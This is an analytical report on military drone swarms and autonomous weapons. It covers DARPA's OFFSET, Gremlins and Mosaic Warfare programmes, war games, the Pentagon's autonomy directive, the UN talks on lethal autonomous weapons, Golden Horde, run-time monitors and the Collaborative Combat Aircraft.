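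The 3 percent figure is not very reliable. Both commanders had helped to build the system and used it for several hours a week, so a newly trained soldier would probably find it harder. Because of rain, four of the twelve measured sessions took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a person supervising one drone, even though watching was a large part of the commanders' job. The noise meter also failed often, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values in a plausible range.

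The "one commander" arrangement also took 12 or 13 people to run 174 robots, or roughly 13 robots per person. Northrop Grumman's operator took directions from a separate swarm commander, an engineer watched the robots' health, and an operations officer ran the launch site with eight or nine helpers. That is still far fewer people per vehicle than a Predator needs, and Taranta and colleagues expect better hardware to reduce the need for helpers. But much of the reduction in staff came from using small robots over short distances for a few hours.

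### Catching a Gremlin

The Gremlins drone was the X-61A, a jet that a C-130 transport aircraft carried under its wing. In 2018, DARPA chose a team led by the defence company Dynetics to build and demonstrate the system, according to The War Zone. To recover a drone, the C-130 lowered a stabilised device on a cable, well below and behind the aircraft. The drone flew up to the device, docked and shut down its engine, and the crew winched it aboard. DARPA wanted a drone that could fly far from its base and be ready to fly again within about a day.

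The first X-61A crashed at the end of its first flight, in November 2019, when its main parachute failed to open. DARPA (2020) reported that in the next year's tests, three drones each flew for more than two hours and together made nine attempts to dock. All nine missed by inches because the drone and the docking device moved more than the engineers had expected. The drones landed by parachute.

On 29 October 2021, a C-130 launched two X-61As over Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and recovered one in midair, according to AIN's *Gremlins UAV Demonstrates First Mid-Air Recovery* (2021). Another X-61A crashed during the same tests, and The Aviationist's *DARPA’s X-61A Gremlin Air Vehicle (GAV) Recovered Inflight For The First Time* (2021) attributes the crash to a fault in its power system. ASDNews (2021) reported that the three drones made four flights that month, totalling 6.7 hours, and that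 the team got one ready to fly again in about 24 hours.

The catch showed that airborne recovery was feasible. Lieutenant Colonel Paul Calhoun, who ran the program, said it showed the feasibility of "safe, reliable airborne recovery", but one success after nine failures is not evidence of reliability. The program had hoped to catch four drones within half an hour.

The drones demonstrated even less of the intended teamwork. DARPA wanted Gremlins to work as swarms, and from 2020 it reported that they had flown every planned formation position and that their safety features had worked. Holding position near a C-130 takes precise software, but it is the same kind of achievement as the Chinese formation flights. DARPA announced no test in which several X-61As divided up a search or continued a mission after losing contact with their operators. Scott Wierzbanowski, who managed Gremlins until 2021,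 had overseen such tests in CODE.

### Why neither entered service

Before OFFSET's last experiment, Janes reported that each of the two integrators would try to have one operator control more than 200 ground and aerial drones. Neither reached that number. Buyers had little reason to rush to buy the robots, which were commercial models, some costing only $750, that flew for minutes at a time and struggled with wind, doorways and phone reception. The control software was the more lasting product, but a buyer would have had to move it to sturdier machines and test it against jamming.

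Gremlins demonstrated the hardest part of its design, catching a drone in flight, once. Calhoun said afterwards that the team would analyse the data and decide what to do next, but DARPA publicised no further recoveries. A buyer would have had to acquire a converted transport aircraft, a catching system and enough drones to make reuse worthwhile before knowing how often a catch would fail.

Northrop Grumman and the US government still maintained the company's OFFSET software in 2023, and Taranta and colleagues planned more field tests. Adams has applied the workload results to civilian uses, such as one person supervising many delivery drones, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. Heron Systems, whose software let robots hold auctions without the operator, became part of the defence company Shield AI in 2021. Shield AI later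 supplied mission autonomy for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, but it has not said whether this includes any of the auction software from Fort Benning.

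## Mosaic Warfare and command by available communications

DARPA also saw Gremlins as part of a larger plan, which it named Mosaic Warfare in August 2017. Tom Burns, head of the agency's Strategic Technology Office, and Dan Patt, the deputy director, coined the name. They wanted the armed forces to rely less on expensive aircraft and ships that each do many jobs, and more on cheap ones that commanders could combine in new ways during a battle. According to DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (2017), stealth aircraft and precision weapons gave the United States less of an advantage than before, because other countries could now get similar technology. New American systems also took so long to build that some were out of date on delivery.

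### Tiles and puzzle pieces

Burns compared existing weapons to the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, which fit in only one place, whereas a tile can go anywhere in a mosaic. Magnuson (2018), in *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare*, gives the example of four F-16s against four enemy fighters. The commander sends four fairly cheap drones ahead of the F-16s, each with a different sensor or weapon. The enemy then faces eight aircraft without knowing what each can do. If the enemy shoots down one drone, the commander can send another or change the plan.

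Patt argues for resilience by counting the ways a force can attack. Suppose an attack needs a sensor, a decision-maker, and a weapon. Four fighters that each carry all three and share nothing can attack in four ways. If planners put the same 12 parts on 12 linked aircraft, any sensor can work with any decision-maker and any weapon, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. Shooting down a fighter destroys three parts, but shooting down a sensor drone destroys only one and leaves 48 ways to attack.

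These combinations exist only while the aircraft can communicate. Patt told Magnuson that the hard part was getting the pieces to pursue a common objective "without perfect communications and without planning everything in advance".

### Commanding whatever is in reach

Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) proposed a way to do this in *Mosaic Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank in Washington. Patt had helped invent the concept and DARPA paid for the study, so it was not an outside assessment.

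Armed forces usually decide who commands whom and then build a radio network to match. Clark and colleagues argue that heavy jamming in a war may prevent any network from doing this reliably. They would reverse the order and have commanders direct the forces they can currently reach. Software would identify these units and leave out any that are too hard to reach or not needed. They call this "context-centric" command, control and communications.

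In the valley search, a jammer might cut the mission commander's link to Aircraft 2 and 3. A lieutenant on a nearby ridge who could still reach both would then take command of them. Clark and colleagues also want one person to command all the units on related tasks, because two commanders who cannot talk to each other may choose conflicting priorities. Locating the radar requires bearings from two aircraft, so the software should give the lieutenant command of both aircraft.

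The US military already expects subordinates to act on their own when they lose contact, a practice it calls mission command. But junior officers such as lieutenants have no planning staff, and Clark and colleagues fear that they would make poor decisions or fall back on standard tactics that an enemy could predict. They propose having people set the tasks and software work out how to carry them out.

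In the study's war games, a commander typed a request describing the task, its context, priority, timing and location, and how much risk was acceptable. The commander also estimated the enemy's strength and chose which of the reachable units the software could use. For example, the lieutenant might ask for the radar's position by 14:00, make that the top priority, accept the loss of one aircraft, and assume that two missile launchers guard the radar.

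The software then ran an auction in which units bid according to how well they could do each task. It returned three plans, each listing the units for every task and implying certain tactics. Each plan had a single score, which combined the force's strength against the estimated enemy with how closely the plan matched the request. Players could not write their own plans. If they disliked all three, they had to change the request and run the software again, which kept them from returning to familiar tactics.

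Once the commander has chosen a plan, the units carry it out. If they lose contact, they rely on their own sensors and on a model of what the other units are probably doing. The HIPC robots in Lott and Honary's simulations made similar predictions. The units report back when they finish, when they find they cannot finish, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about, such as an unexpected enemy unit appearing.

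Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of units can change while the commander is reading the plans. They expect this to matter less than it does with a human staff, which takes longer to plan.

### Three war games set in 2035

CSBA tested the idea in three war games. In the first, American forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking its neighbours. In the third and hardest, they had to break up a network of radars, missiles, aircraft and ships in Tanzania, Kenya and the nearby ocean.

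In each game, CSBA gave two American sides forces of roughly equal total strength, and they played separately against the same kind of enemy. To pay for the Mosaic force, CSBA assumed that the Pentagon would move about $100 billion of some $2.3 trillion in procurement spending up to 2035 into smaller and simpler units.

| | Traditional side | Mosaic side |
|---|---|---|
| Force | current plans projected forward | some large units, many small ones |
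| Players | one team | a command cell and three planning cells, with more people in total |
| Planning | by hand | software proposed three plans |
| Progress in the third game | still attacking missile launchers in the last phase | reached its objectives after two of three phases |
| Losses in the third game | fewer units, but more than three times the cost | more units, mostly small or uncrewed |

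Both sides began the third game with a strategy of attacking in many places at once. The Traditional side lost so many of its few, expensive units that it had to attack one place at a time. The Mosaic side could spread out, concentrate on the main missile sites, and spread out again. It also planned faster, because players treated the software's plans as "85 percent solutions" and only adjusted them.

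The games cannot show which change produced these results, because the Mosaic side had different forces, planning software and more people. Clark and colleagues accept that the Traditional side might have planned faster with a similar tool. A better design would have had four teams, so that each force played once with the software and once without. In the third game, the Traditional side also closed part of the gap by leaving the details to its subordinate crews, as mission command already allows. That worked until losses mounted and tactics needed more attention. The side then spent so long planning its fifth turn that it had no time for a sixth.

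CSBA also scripted the enemy, although the organisers could adjust the script, so the games could not test the study's main claim that a more complex force confuses enemy commanders. CSBA measured complexity as the natural logarithm of the number of possible combinations of sensors, decision-makers and weapons, which gives 4.2 for the 12 linked aircraft and 1.4 for the four separate fighters. Dividing a force into more parts raises this score almost automatically, whether or not an enemy notices.

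CSBA's war games showed how players used the new procedure and what they needed from it. Their results cannot be used to estimate the chance of winning a real war, especially because CSBA assumed that the main technical problems had been solved, with working logistics, planning software and autonomous vehicles. It also assumed that at least one unit in each Mosaic force could periodically contact its commander. The games included some jamming, but they did not test what happens when a force is cut off altogether.

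### When smaller pieces help

DARPA also paid for more cautious studies by the RAND Corporation. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) used a classic game theory problem in which two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it.

Suppose two players compete over three battlefields, each with a total strength of 6. One has two units of strength 3 and sends them to different battlefields at random, leaving the third empty. The other has six units of strength 1 and puts four on one battlefield and one on each of the others. In two of the three possible layouts, the group of four faces a strength-3 unit. The player with small units then wins that battlefield and the one the opponent left empty.

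With 20 units of strength 3, the first player could divide its force almost as finely as the second, so small units would bring less benefit. Grana and colleagues found that the advantage of small units shrinks as forces grow, but persists in large forces if units have different capabilities and the battlefields call for different ones. RAND's *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive Resource Allocation*, a version of the same study, found that dividing a force also made it more robust to random failures when resources were scarce, but not when they were plentiful. The model leaves out distance, fuel and radio contact.

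### Fuel and distance

Small aircraft carry less fuel and fewer weapons than large ones. Clark and colleagues respond that commanders could use more of them, treat them as expendable, store them near the likely battle or carry them there in larger aircraft, as in Gremlins. They assumed in their games that nobody would recover the small units, so the games needed only the launch, which was easier than recovery in Gremlins.

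The games also did not test the longest distances. Each scenario lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles (about 560 kilometres), while Guam is some 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. Even an essay in War on the Rocks that favoured the concept imagined a small team launching explosive drones and then boarding a transport aircraft to reach its next firing site. Clark and colleagues accept that large crewed units would still be needed for transport, long patrols and reassuring allies, and they want to replace only a small fraction of them.

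*Distributed Kill Chains*, a RAND report by O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, compares a Mosaic force to the human immune system, which defeats infections with huge numbers of cells that are already nearby. It concludes that a military version would need large forces stationed forward, much faster mobilisation, or factories close to the fighting. Such a force might also be inefficient, since it depends on having plenty of cheap units to spare. The report notes that the comparison suits a defender better than a force attacking far from home.

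### The links between the pieces

The Mitchell Institute's *Mosaic Warfare*, a report for DARPA, presented the concept as a way to eliminate single points of failure such as critical data links. Spreading functions across more aircraft can provide alternative routes for messages, but it also makes the aircraft depend more on those messages. If jamming splits the 12 aircraft into two groups, each with two sensors, two decision-makers and two weapons, the 64 ways to attack fall to 16. If all the weapons end up in one group and all the sensors in the other, neither group can attack. Four fighters that each perform all three functions can still attack in four ways when none of them can communicate.

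Clark and colleagues reply that units need only occasional contact, mostly with their neighbours, and can predict each other's actions between contacts. They compare this to a ride-sharing service, but ride-sharing drivers rarely lose their phone signal for long, and no adversary is trying to disrupt it.

Simulations in RAND's *Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces* (2021) suggest that the difficulty lies in coordination. Small, specialised units dealt with simple targets faster than large units that could do everything. For targets that required several capabilities, the small units had an advantage only if they were well coordinated. RAND tried several methods of coordination and concluded that the problem needed much more investment.

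Even with clear radio channels, military systems often cannot exchange data because they use different formats. John Waterston, a DARPA program manager, pointed to reports that the F-35A and F-22 fighters could not share data stealthily. Fixing such problems can take many years. The Navy's NIFC-CA project, which lets ships fire at cruise missiles that only a distant aircraft can detect, began in 1996. According to O'Donoughue and colleagues, the Navy declared the first part ready for initial use on its E-2D radar aircraft in 2014. The work took so long partly because several of the component systems were still in development. NIFC-CA uses combinations of systems that engineers chose and tested in advance, whereas a Mosaic commander would assemble new ones during a campaign.

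Engineers can safety-test 64 combinations one by one, but not many thousands, and some of those would use a sensor or weapon for a job its designers never intended. O'Donoughue and colleagues call it "unclear" how such combinations would be certified. They also suggest that early versions might need crewed aircraft so that humans still decide when to use weapons.

### Plans that nobody on the team wrote

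Players in the CSBA games quickly accepted most of the software's plans, including unusual ones. Clark and colleagues count this as evidence that commanders can come to trust such software, but also say that players accepted plans without much question because the game's model was so simple. Players also relied on the single score, although it did not truly measure a force's capability. This looks more like convenience than trust, since trust would also require players to reject bad plans.

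When players did have doubts, they wanted to know which links a plan depended on, how the units would move, and why each unit was there. The game software could not provide this information. Clark and colleagues think real software should, and suggest that commanders use it only for advice until it has proved reliable. They also warn that machine learning could make explanations harder, because its predictions are difficult to trace back to the data.

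The people who carry out a plan may need an explanation even more than the commander who picks it. Clark and colleagues see unusual plans as an advantage because the enemy won't expect them, but friendly pilots won't have rehearsed them. If the lieutenant's link fails halfway through such a plan, a pilot who doesn't know why a drone is circling an empty ridge may send it somewhere that seems more useful and ruin the attack. Task orders would therefore have to state their purpose, as commander's intent does.

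*Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, warns that new technology could concentrate too many decisions at the top by letting political and strategic leaders control a battle in real time. CSBA's scheme gives junior officers more power when links fail, but the same software could let a general direct every drone when the links work.

Complexity may also lead adversaries and allies to misinterpret the force. Clark and colleagues note that an adversary could interpret an unfamiliar, scattered force as preparation for an attack or as a sign of weakness, and strike first. Allies might see it as a lack of resolve.

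### What the armed forces kept

The American armed services took up parts of the concept under other names. The Army's 2022 manual on operations is built around multidomain operations, which also seek to combine sensors and weapons from different services. The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control project aimed to connect the services' weapons and communications. Federal News Network reported that engineers would at first have to build the project's links by hand, while DARPA hoped that artificial intelligence and specialist staff could do it far more flexibly within about five years. CNAS (2020), a draft concept from another Washington think tank, likewise called for forces that could assemble new networks of people and machines while under attack.

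Among DARPA's own programs, the ACK marketplace came closest to the CSBA scheme, but its commanders still had to be able to communicate with the suppliers.

Cheaper aircraft fared better in budgets. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of relatively cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft also fit the idea of adding cheaper aircraft to an existing force. But these are separate purchases, and DARPA had hoped for a continuous supply of new "tiles". *Acquiring a Mosaic Force* (Predd, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) explains why that is difficult, using a game in which players tried to buy a Mosaic force. It found that the Pentagon could already field individual systems quickly, but mostly through exceptions to its normal process, and that those exceptions probably could not supply a whole force. A central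 office with more authority helped players make divisive choices, but it risked sending units new equipment faster than they could train with it.

The idea of letting radio contact determine who commands whom has made the least progress. No American service appears to have adopted it as a general rule, and much of the public work on it is still theoretical. *Analysis of a Distributed Command-and-Control Algorithm to Implement Mosaic Warfare* (2024) tests software for aircraft that can communicate locally but not across the whole force. The software sorts radar, command and strike aircraft into small groups, then plans how each group and aircraft should move towards its targets. How much freedom users gave individual aircraft notably affected how far those aircraft flew and how many weapons they used. Someone must choose that setting before the mission. The simulations included only stationary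 targets.

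## Limits in space, time and target class

The freedom setting in those Mosaic simulations is hard to relate to anything outside the software. Operating limits are easier for a commander to understand. The commander draws an area on a map, sets a time window, lists the permitted types of target and caps the number of attacks. The software makes the decisions within those limits.

Loitering weapons have worked roughly like this for decades, circling over an area until they detect a target and then diving onto it. Israel's Harpy, already on the export market in the 1990s, searches for radar transmissions and needs no further order after launch.

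### Four limits on one weapon

Suppose planners send a weapon like the Harpy into the valley instead of the four aircraft. They last located the truck-mounted radar at noon, and they allow the weapon to search for 30 minutes within a square with 10-kilometre sides, centred on where they located it. It may dive once, and only on a signal from that type of radar. Nobody can contact it after launch.

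The commander cannot know where the weapon will strike, or whether it will. But a friendly aircraft 15 kilometres from the square can ignore it, and friendly troops with a similar radar can enter the square at 12:31. If the weapon flew a fixed route, the commander would know exactly where it was going, but it would almost certainly miss a radar that had moved.

Planners might first want to enlarge the area, because a truck driving at 40 kilometres per hour can get from the centre of the square to its edge in seven and a half minutes. To be sure of keeping it inside for the full half-hour, they would need a square with 40-kilometre sides, which has 16 times the area. If the region has one other transmitter per 1,000 square kilometres that the weapon could mistake for the radar, the small square contains 0.1 of them on average and the large one 1.6. A small square can also become dangerous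 if families fleeing the fighting stop for the night beside the parked radar, because the boundary stays the same and the weapon may still attack.

Even in the same small square, a longer time window makes it more likely that conditions will change after the planners launch the weapon. If there is a 5 percent chance each hour of a change that would make an attack wrong, such as a friendly unit arriving, the risk is about 2.5 percent in 30 minutes and 26 percent in six hours. But an enemy crew that has seen such weapons before can wait out a 30-minute window with its radar off. That may still be enough if the commander only wants transport aircraft to cross safely during that time. Even a short window can be too long when events move quickly. If the window opens at 12:00 and the two sides agree to a ceasefire at 12:10, the weapon could still attack for another 20 minutes because it cannot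 receive the news.

Target types are harder to define than areas or times. The weapon recognises a radar by features of its signal, such as its frequency and the interval between pulses. A broad list of accepted signals catches a radar whose crew has changed its settings, but also lets in more civilian transmitters. A narrow list lets in fewer, but an enemy can still copy a listed signal exactly. If eight of every ten matching signals come from cheap decoys, only one dive in five hits a real radar without another check. Adding a camera that correctly accepts 95 percent of real radars and wrongly accepts 10 percent of decoys raises that share to about 70 percent. The other 30 percent of dives hit decoys, and could kill people if the enemy has put the decoys on the roofs of occupied buildings.

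A correct identification can also lead to a wrong attack. Ukraine and Russia both operate air-defence systems of Soviet design, so a list of radar types alone would not distinguish friendly radars from enemy ones. The list also would not show whether a hospital is next to a correctly identified radar.

A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from any of these mistakes. A single weapon that destroys itself on impact can attack only once, but a team needs an explicit cap. If planners accidentally put a friendly radar type on the target list, 20 weapons could make 20 wrong attacks, while a cap of three would stop them after three. The cap holds only if the team can keep a shared count of its attacks. If jamming splits the team into two groups that each know only their own attacks, they could make six. Before launch, planners can avoid this by giving only three of the weapons permission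 to attack, but if the enemy shoots those three down, the other 17 cannot attack.

Short flight times once limited where and when a weapon could strike. In *Army of None*, Scharre contrasts the Harpy, which can search for about two and a half hours, with the American HARM anti-radar missile, which flies for about four and a half minutes. A HARM crew normally has a particular radar in mind, and the situation has little time to change during the missile's flight. Long-endurance weapons lack this built-in limit, so planners now have to set limits on space and time deliberately.

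### Directive 3000.09

The difference between the HARM and the Harpy roughly matches a distinction in American policy. Under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself once activated. Homing missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on.

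The weapon in the valley could therefore fall into either category, even with the same seeker and software. If the seeker switched on for 20 seconds over a site where the radar had just been transmitting, an operator would in effect have selected the target. If it searched 1,600 square kilometres for six hours, the operator would have selected only a type of target, and the weapon would select which radar to hit.

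Under the 2012 version of the directive, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was allowed to engage only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The Switchblade munition's continued pursuit of a chosen target fits this rule. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft would also comply if a person approves each weapon release, as the Air Force intends. The current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has the same effect, because it excludes a weapon that picks new targets on its own.

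Time and area matter more for an autonomous weapon because it may pick new targets while out of contact. In 2012 the Pentagon required designers to make weapons finish their engagements within a time consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), added a limit on area and also covers other relevant limits on the environment and the operation. Scharre (2023) noticed this addition and a softer testing requirement in the same passage. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons would work as intended, and now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will.

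These requirements set no numerical limits. A commander may intend a weapon to search for ten minutes or ten hours, and the weapon meets the requirements if it stops when the commander intended. This lets planners allow more time over empty sea than over a town. The policy therefore requires a weapon to stay within its limits, but the limits themselves depend on the commander's judgment, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

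Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. It knew of no weapon that had gone through the directive's review by senior officials by 2019. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or designers had kept their weapons within the semi-autonomous category.

The White House ordered another revision on 5 June 2026. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews afterwards. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to the rules.

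CSIS wants the revision to treat a whole kill chain as a weapon system. One drone might detect a radar, a second confirm its type and a third fire at the coordinates it receives. Viewed alone, the third looks like an ordinary armed drone attacking a target that someone else selected, but the three together may have selected and attacked the radar with no person involved. Limits would then have to apply to the team, as the cap on attacks does.

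### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

Several international proposals would turn such limits into general rules. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for limits on the target types, duration, area and scale of attacks by autonomous weapons, and for keeping these weapons away from places where civilians are present. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people.

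In a working paper for the latest UN talks, the ICRC (2026) again asked for a ban on targeting people and a rule restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Under the law of war, an object can be a legitimate target because of what it is, such as a tank, or how it is used, such as a farmhouse that soldiers have turned into a headquarters. The radar in the valley is military by nature, but an airport radar that has begun to guide enemy fighters is military only by use. A weapon that finds targets by their signals cannot easily detect when this use begins or ends. The rule would not protect the refugees beside a military radar, so the ICRC also wants limits on time and place.

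The UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In December 2025 the expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed almost the same limits as the valley example: types of target, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. States would use these limits so that the people responsible could anticipate and control a weapon's effects, and would ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without a person's involvement. Under that rule, the weapon in the valley could not enlarge its square on its own when the truck drove out of it.

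The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, although Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, had reported that day that agreement was uncertain. The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, his summary covered human judgment and control, risk reduction, and accountability, but he did not mention how much of December's list of limits had survived. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

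According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained before the adoption that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class and the weapon decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. A list of radar types therefore limits an autonomous weapon but does not amount to human selection of a target. American policy draws a similar distinction between the HARM and the Harpy.

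Governments that want binding rules argue that general principles are too open to interpretation. Austria's delegate said legal clarity was needed to avoid "a myriad of national approaches", and that technology was moving too fast for another round of discussion without negotiations. Switzerland, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), wanted the text to keep two tiers, banning some weapons and regulating others.

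Russia holds that the law of war already applies to weapons with artificial intelligence and that there is no convincing case for further restrictions. Its delegate said that such weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States also considers existing law sufficient. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, some American defence leaders have said that the country may have to develop these weapons if its competitors do. Türkiye's delegate did not accept that human control means constant direct control in every phase, and did not want the text to lead to a treaty or states to have to share source code or training data.

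Much of this dispute is about who may judge whether the limits were adequate. The December draft set no maximum area or duration, so even a binding version could have left a commander free to choose six hours over open sea and ten minutes near a town. But other governments could then have questioned whether the choice was lawful and demanded accountability. Checking would be hard, because an attack that stayed within its limits may look the same from outside as one that had none. Investigators would need the mission file, the kind of information Türkiye and others want to protect.

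Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met again in November and agreed to continue talks, with the aim of regulating these weapons by 2028. According to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

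### Golden Horde

The US Air Force had already built limits of this kind into a collaborating weapon. Its research laboratory ran the Golden Horde program from 2019 to 2021, using 250-pound glide bombs called Small Diameter Bombs. Engineers added a radio for exchanging messages between bombs in flight, a seeker for detecting GPS jammers, and a processor for the collaboration software.

Planners loaded plays into the bombs before the flight. A play might have the bombs divide a list of targets by priority, or hit one target at the same moment. The software could use a play only when its conditions were met, and had to obey rules that no play could override, such as staying out of no-strike areas. CODE's engineers also had to turn rules of engagement into conditions that a computer can check. The laboratory stressed that the bombs chose only among set plays and did not use machine learning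 to pick targets. Each bomb also carried the coordinates of a fallback target in case it received no better instruction.

In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two of the bombs. According to the laboratory, they began communicating with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their rules ranked the jammer below other targets, so they jointly selected the two highest-priority targets instead. They hit neither, because an "improper weapon software load" kept the new target coordinates from reaching the part of each bomb that steers it. Both bombs flew to the fallback target.

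The collaboration system as a whole failed the test, but the test was a fairly good trial of the fallback. Engineers had made the safe choice the default, so a bomb went to the target a person had chosen before take-off unless the collaboration software sent new coordinates. If the fault had made the software send wrong coordinates instead of none, the fallback target would not have helped, and the engineers would have had to rely on a separate check that the coordinates lay outside the no-strike areas.

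A fallback target also suits a glide bomb better than a loitering weapon. The bomb is in the air for only a few minutes, so an empty patch of ground is likely to stay empty. If a loitering weapon flies for six hours, shepherds may have camped there in the meantime. The weapon would then have the Predator's problem of a stored destination that was safe when somebody chose it but may not be safe now.

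The laboratory released four bombs in a second test in February 2021 and six in a third that May. It reported that the bombs struck together at agreed times, and that a ground station sent them a new target during the last flight. The tests succeeded, but on a test range with targets that the engineers had placed. The published accounts do not describe a trial in which a bomb's preferred target lay inside a no-strike area, which would have tested the limits more directly. The Air Force did not field the bombs, and the laboratory moved its work on collaborating weapons to a mostly simulated test environment called Colosseum.

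### Run-time monitors

A no-strike area is only useful if the software enforces it every time. That is hard to guarantee for a program with dozens of interacting plays, and harder for a trained policy, because nobody can test every situation it might encounter. Engineers therefore often put the limits in a second, much simpler program called a run-time monitor, which monitors the complex software and takes control if the aircraft is about to cross a boundary. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. In 2017, the standards body ASTM published a standard for using such monitors on drones.

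The design has three parts. The complex software proposes an action, such as a turn towards a radar signal. The monitor calculates whether the aircraft could still stay within its limits after that action. If not, the monitor switches control to a backup program that does one simple thing, such as turn back towards the centre of the area. Engineers can test the monitor and the backup very thoroughly because both are small, and do not need to understand why the complex software proposed an action that would breach the limits.

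It is difficult to choose when to switch. Suppose the loitering weapon flies straight at the edge of its square at 50 metres per second. The monitor needs a second to react, during which the weapon travels 50 metres. A turn at 30 degrees of bank has a radius of about 440 metres, so the weapon gets that much closer to the edge before it is flying parallel to it. Allowing 30 metres for satellite navigation errors, the monitor has to act about 520 metres before the boundary. A wind of 15 metres per second blowing towards the edge raises this to about 760 metres. If the monitor ignores the wind, the weapon crosses the boundary even if all the software works as designed.

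Crewed aircraft already use a system of this kind. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision system, which continually compares the path of an emergency pull-up with a stored map of the terrain. It takes control only when the pilot would otherwise react too late, then rolls the wings level and climbs. Its designers had to delay intervention until nearly the last moment because pilots would have switched off a system that interrupted low flying whenever the ground was near. Similarly, a monitor that intervenes too early on a drone keeps it away from targets it was allowed to reach.

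Monitors work best for limits that an aircraft can measure directly. The number of weapons fired is certain and a clock is very reliable, but position depends on navigation. If satellite jamming means the weapon's estimated position could be wrong by a kilometre, the monitor has to keep the weapon a kilometre inside every edge of the 10-kilometre square, which leaves 64 of the 100 square kilometres. The error grows as the jamming continues, so the usable area shrinks.

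A monitor for target types is much weaker. To check that the object ahead is an air-defence radar, it must be able to recognise one, and if it uses the same classifier as the main software, it will make the same mistakes. A separate sensor helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the main software. The weapon may have no measurement of civilians near the target.

The backup also needs a safe action. An F-16 that climbs away from a mountain is out of danger, and a surveillance drone can circle inside its area until the fuel runs low. But a loitering weapon that cannot land has to come down somewhere when its time expires. Its designers can have it destroy itself in the air, disarm its warhead or dive into a chosen spot, and each of these can fail. If the monitor cuts off an attack in the last two seconds of a dive, the weapon may hit the ground a few hundred metres from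 a target that planners had judged safe to strike. Designers therefore usually have to set a point in the dive after which the monitor no longer intervenes.

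## Collaborative Combat Aircraft, 2019 to 2026

The US Air Force's newest drones also separate simple, dependable software from complex software, partly so the service can buy the two from different companies. A pilot flying a crewed fighter will direct these Collaborative Combat Aircraft, probably within range of enemy jammers. The idea draws heavily on two research programs that began in 2019, Skyborg and Air Combat Evolution.

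### Skyborg and Air Combat Evolution

Skyborg was an Air Force Research Laboratory program to write software that could fly many kinds of cheap jet. Leidos, a defence contractor, built the core system, which first flew on 29 April 2021 aboard a Kratos Mako, a small drone derived from a target aircraft. During the flight of just over two hours from Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, the software followed navigation commands, kept the Mako within its performance limits and reacted to boundaries that planners had drawn on a map. Eight weeks later the same system flew General Atomics' much larger Avenger. In October 2021 it flew two Avengers together, which exchanged messages while a ground station sent them commands.

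These flights showed that engineers could move one program between very different aircraft within weeks. The flying was simple, and an ordinary autopilot could have done most of it. The Air Force had hoped to have an early operational version by the end of 2023, but instead carried the technology over to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution gave its software a harder flying task but a simpler goal. In August 2020, eight teams entered programs in a contest of simulated F-16 dogfights. The winning program, from Heron Systems, the company that had written auction software for OFFSET, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. It was a trained policy, and it received its opponent's exact position from the simulator, which no real sensor could provide. It also fired head-on at very close range, which pilots may not do in training because of the risk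 of collision.

FlightGlobal (2026) reports that Hivemind, software made by Heron's new owner, Shield AI, later flew the X-62, an F-16 modified for computer control. In September 2023, the X-62 flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 with safety pilots aboard. DARPA said that the safety pilots never had to switch off the software during the dogfights, but did not say who won. It also said that engineers had made more than 100,000 line changes to flight-critical code over 21 flights.

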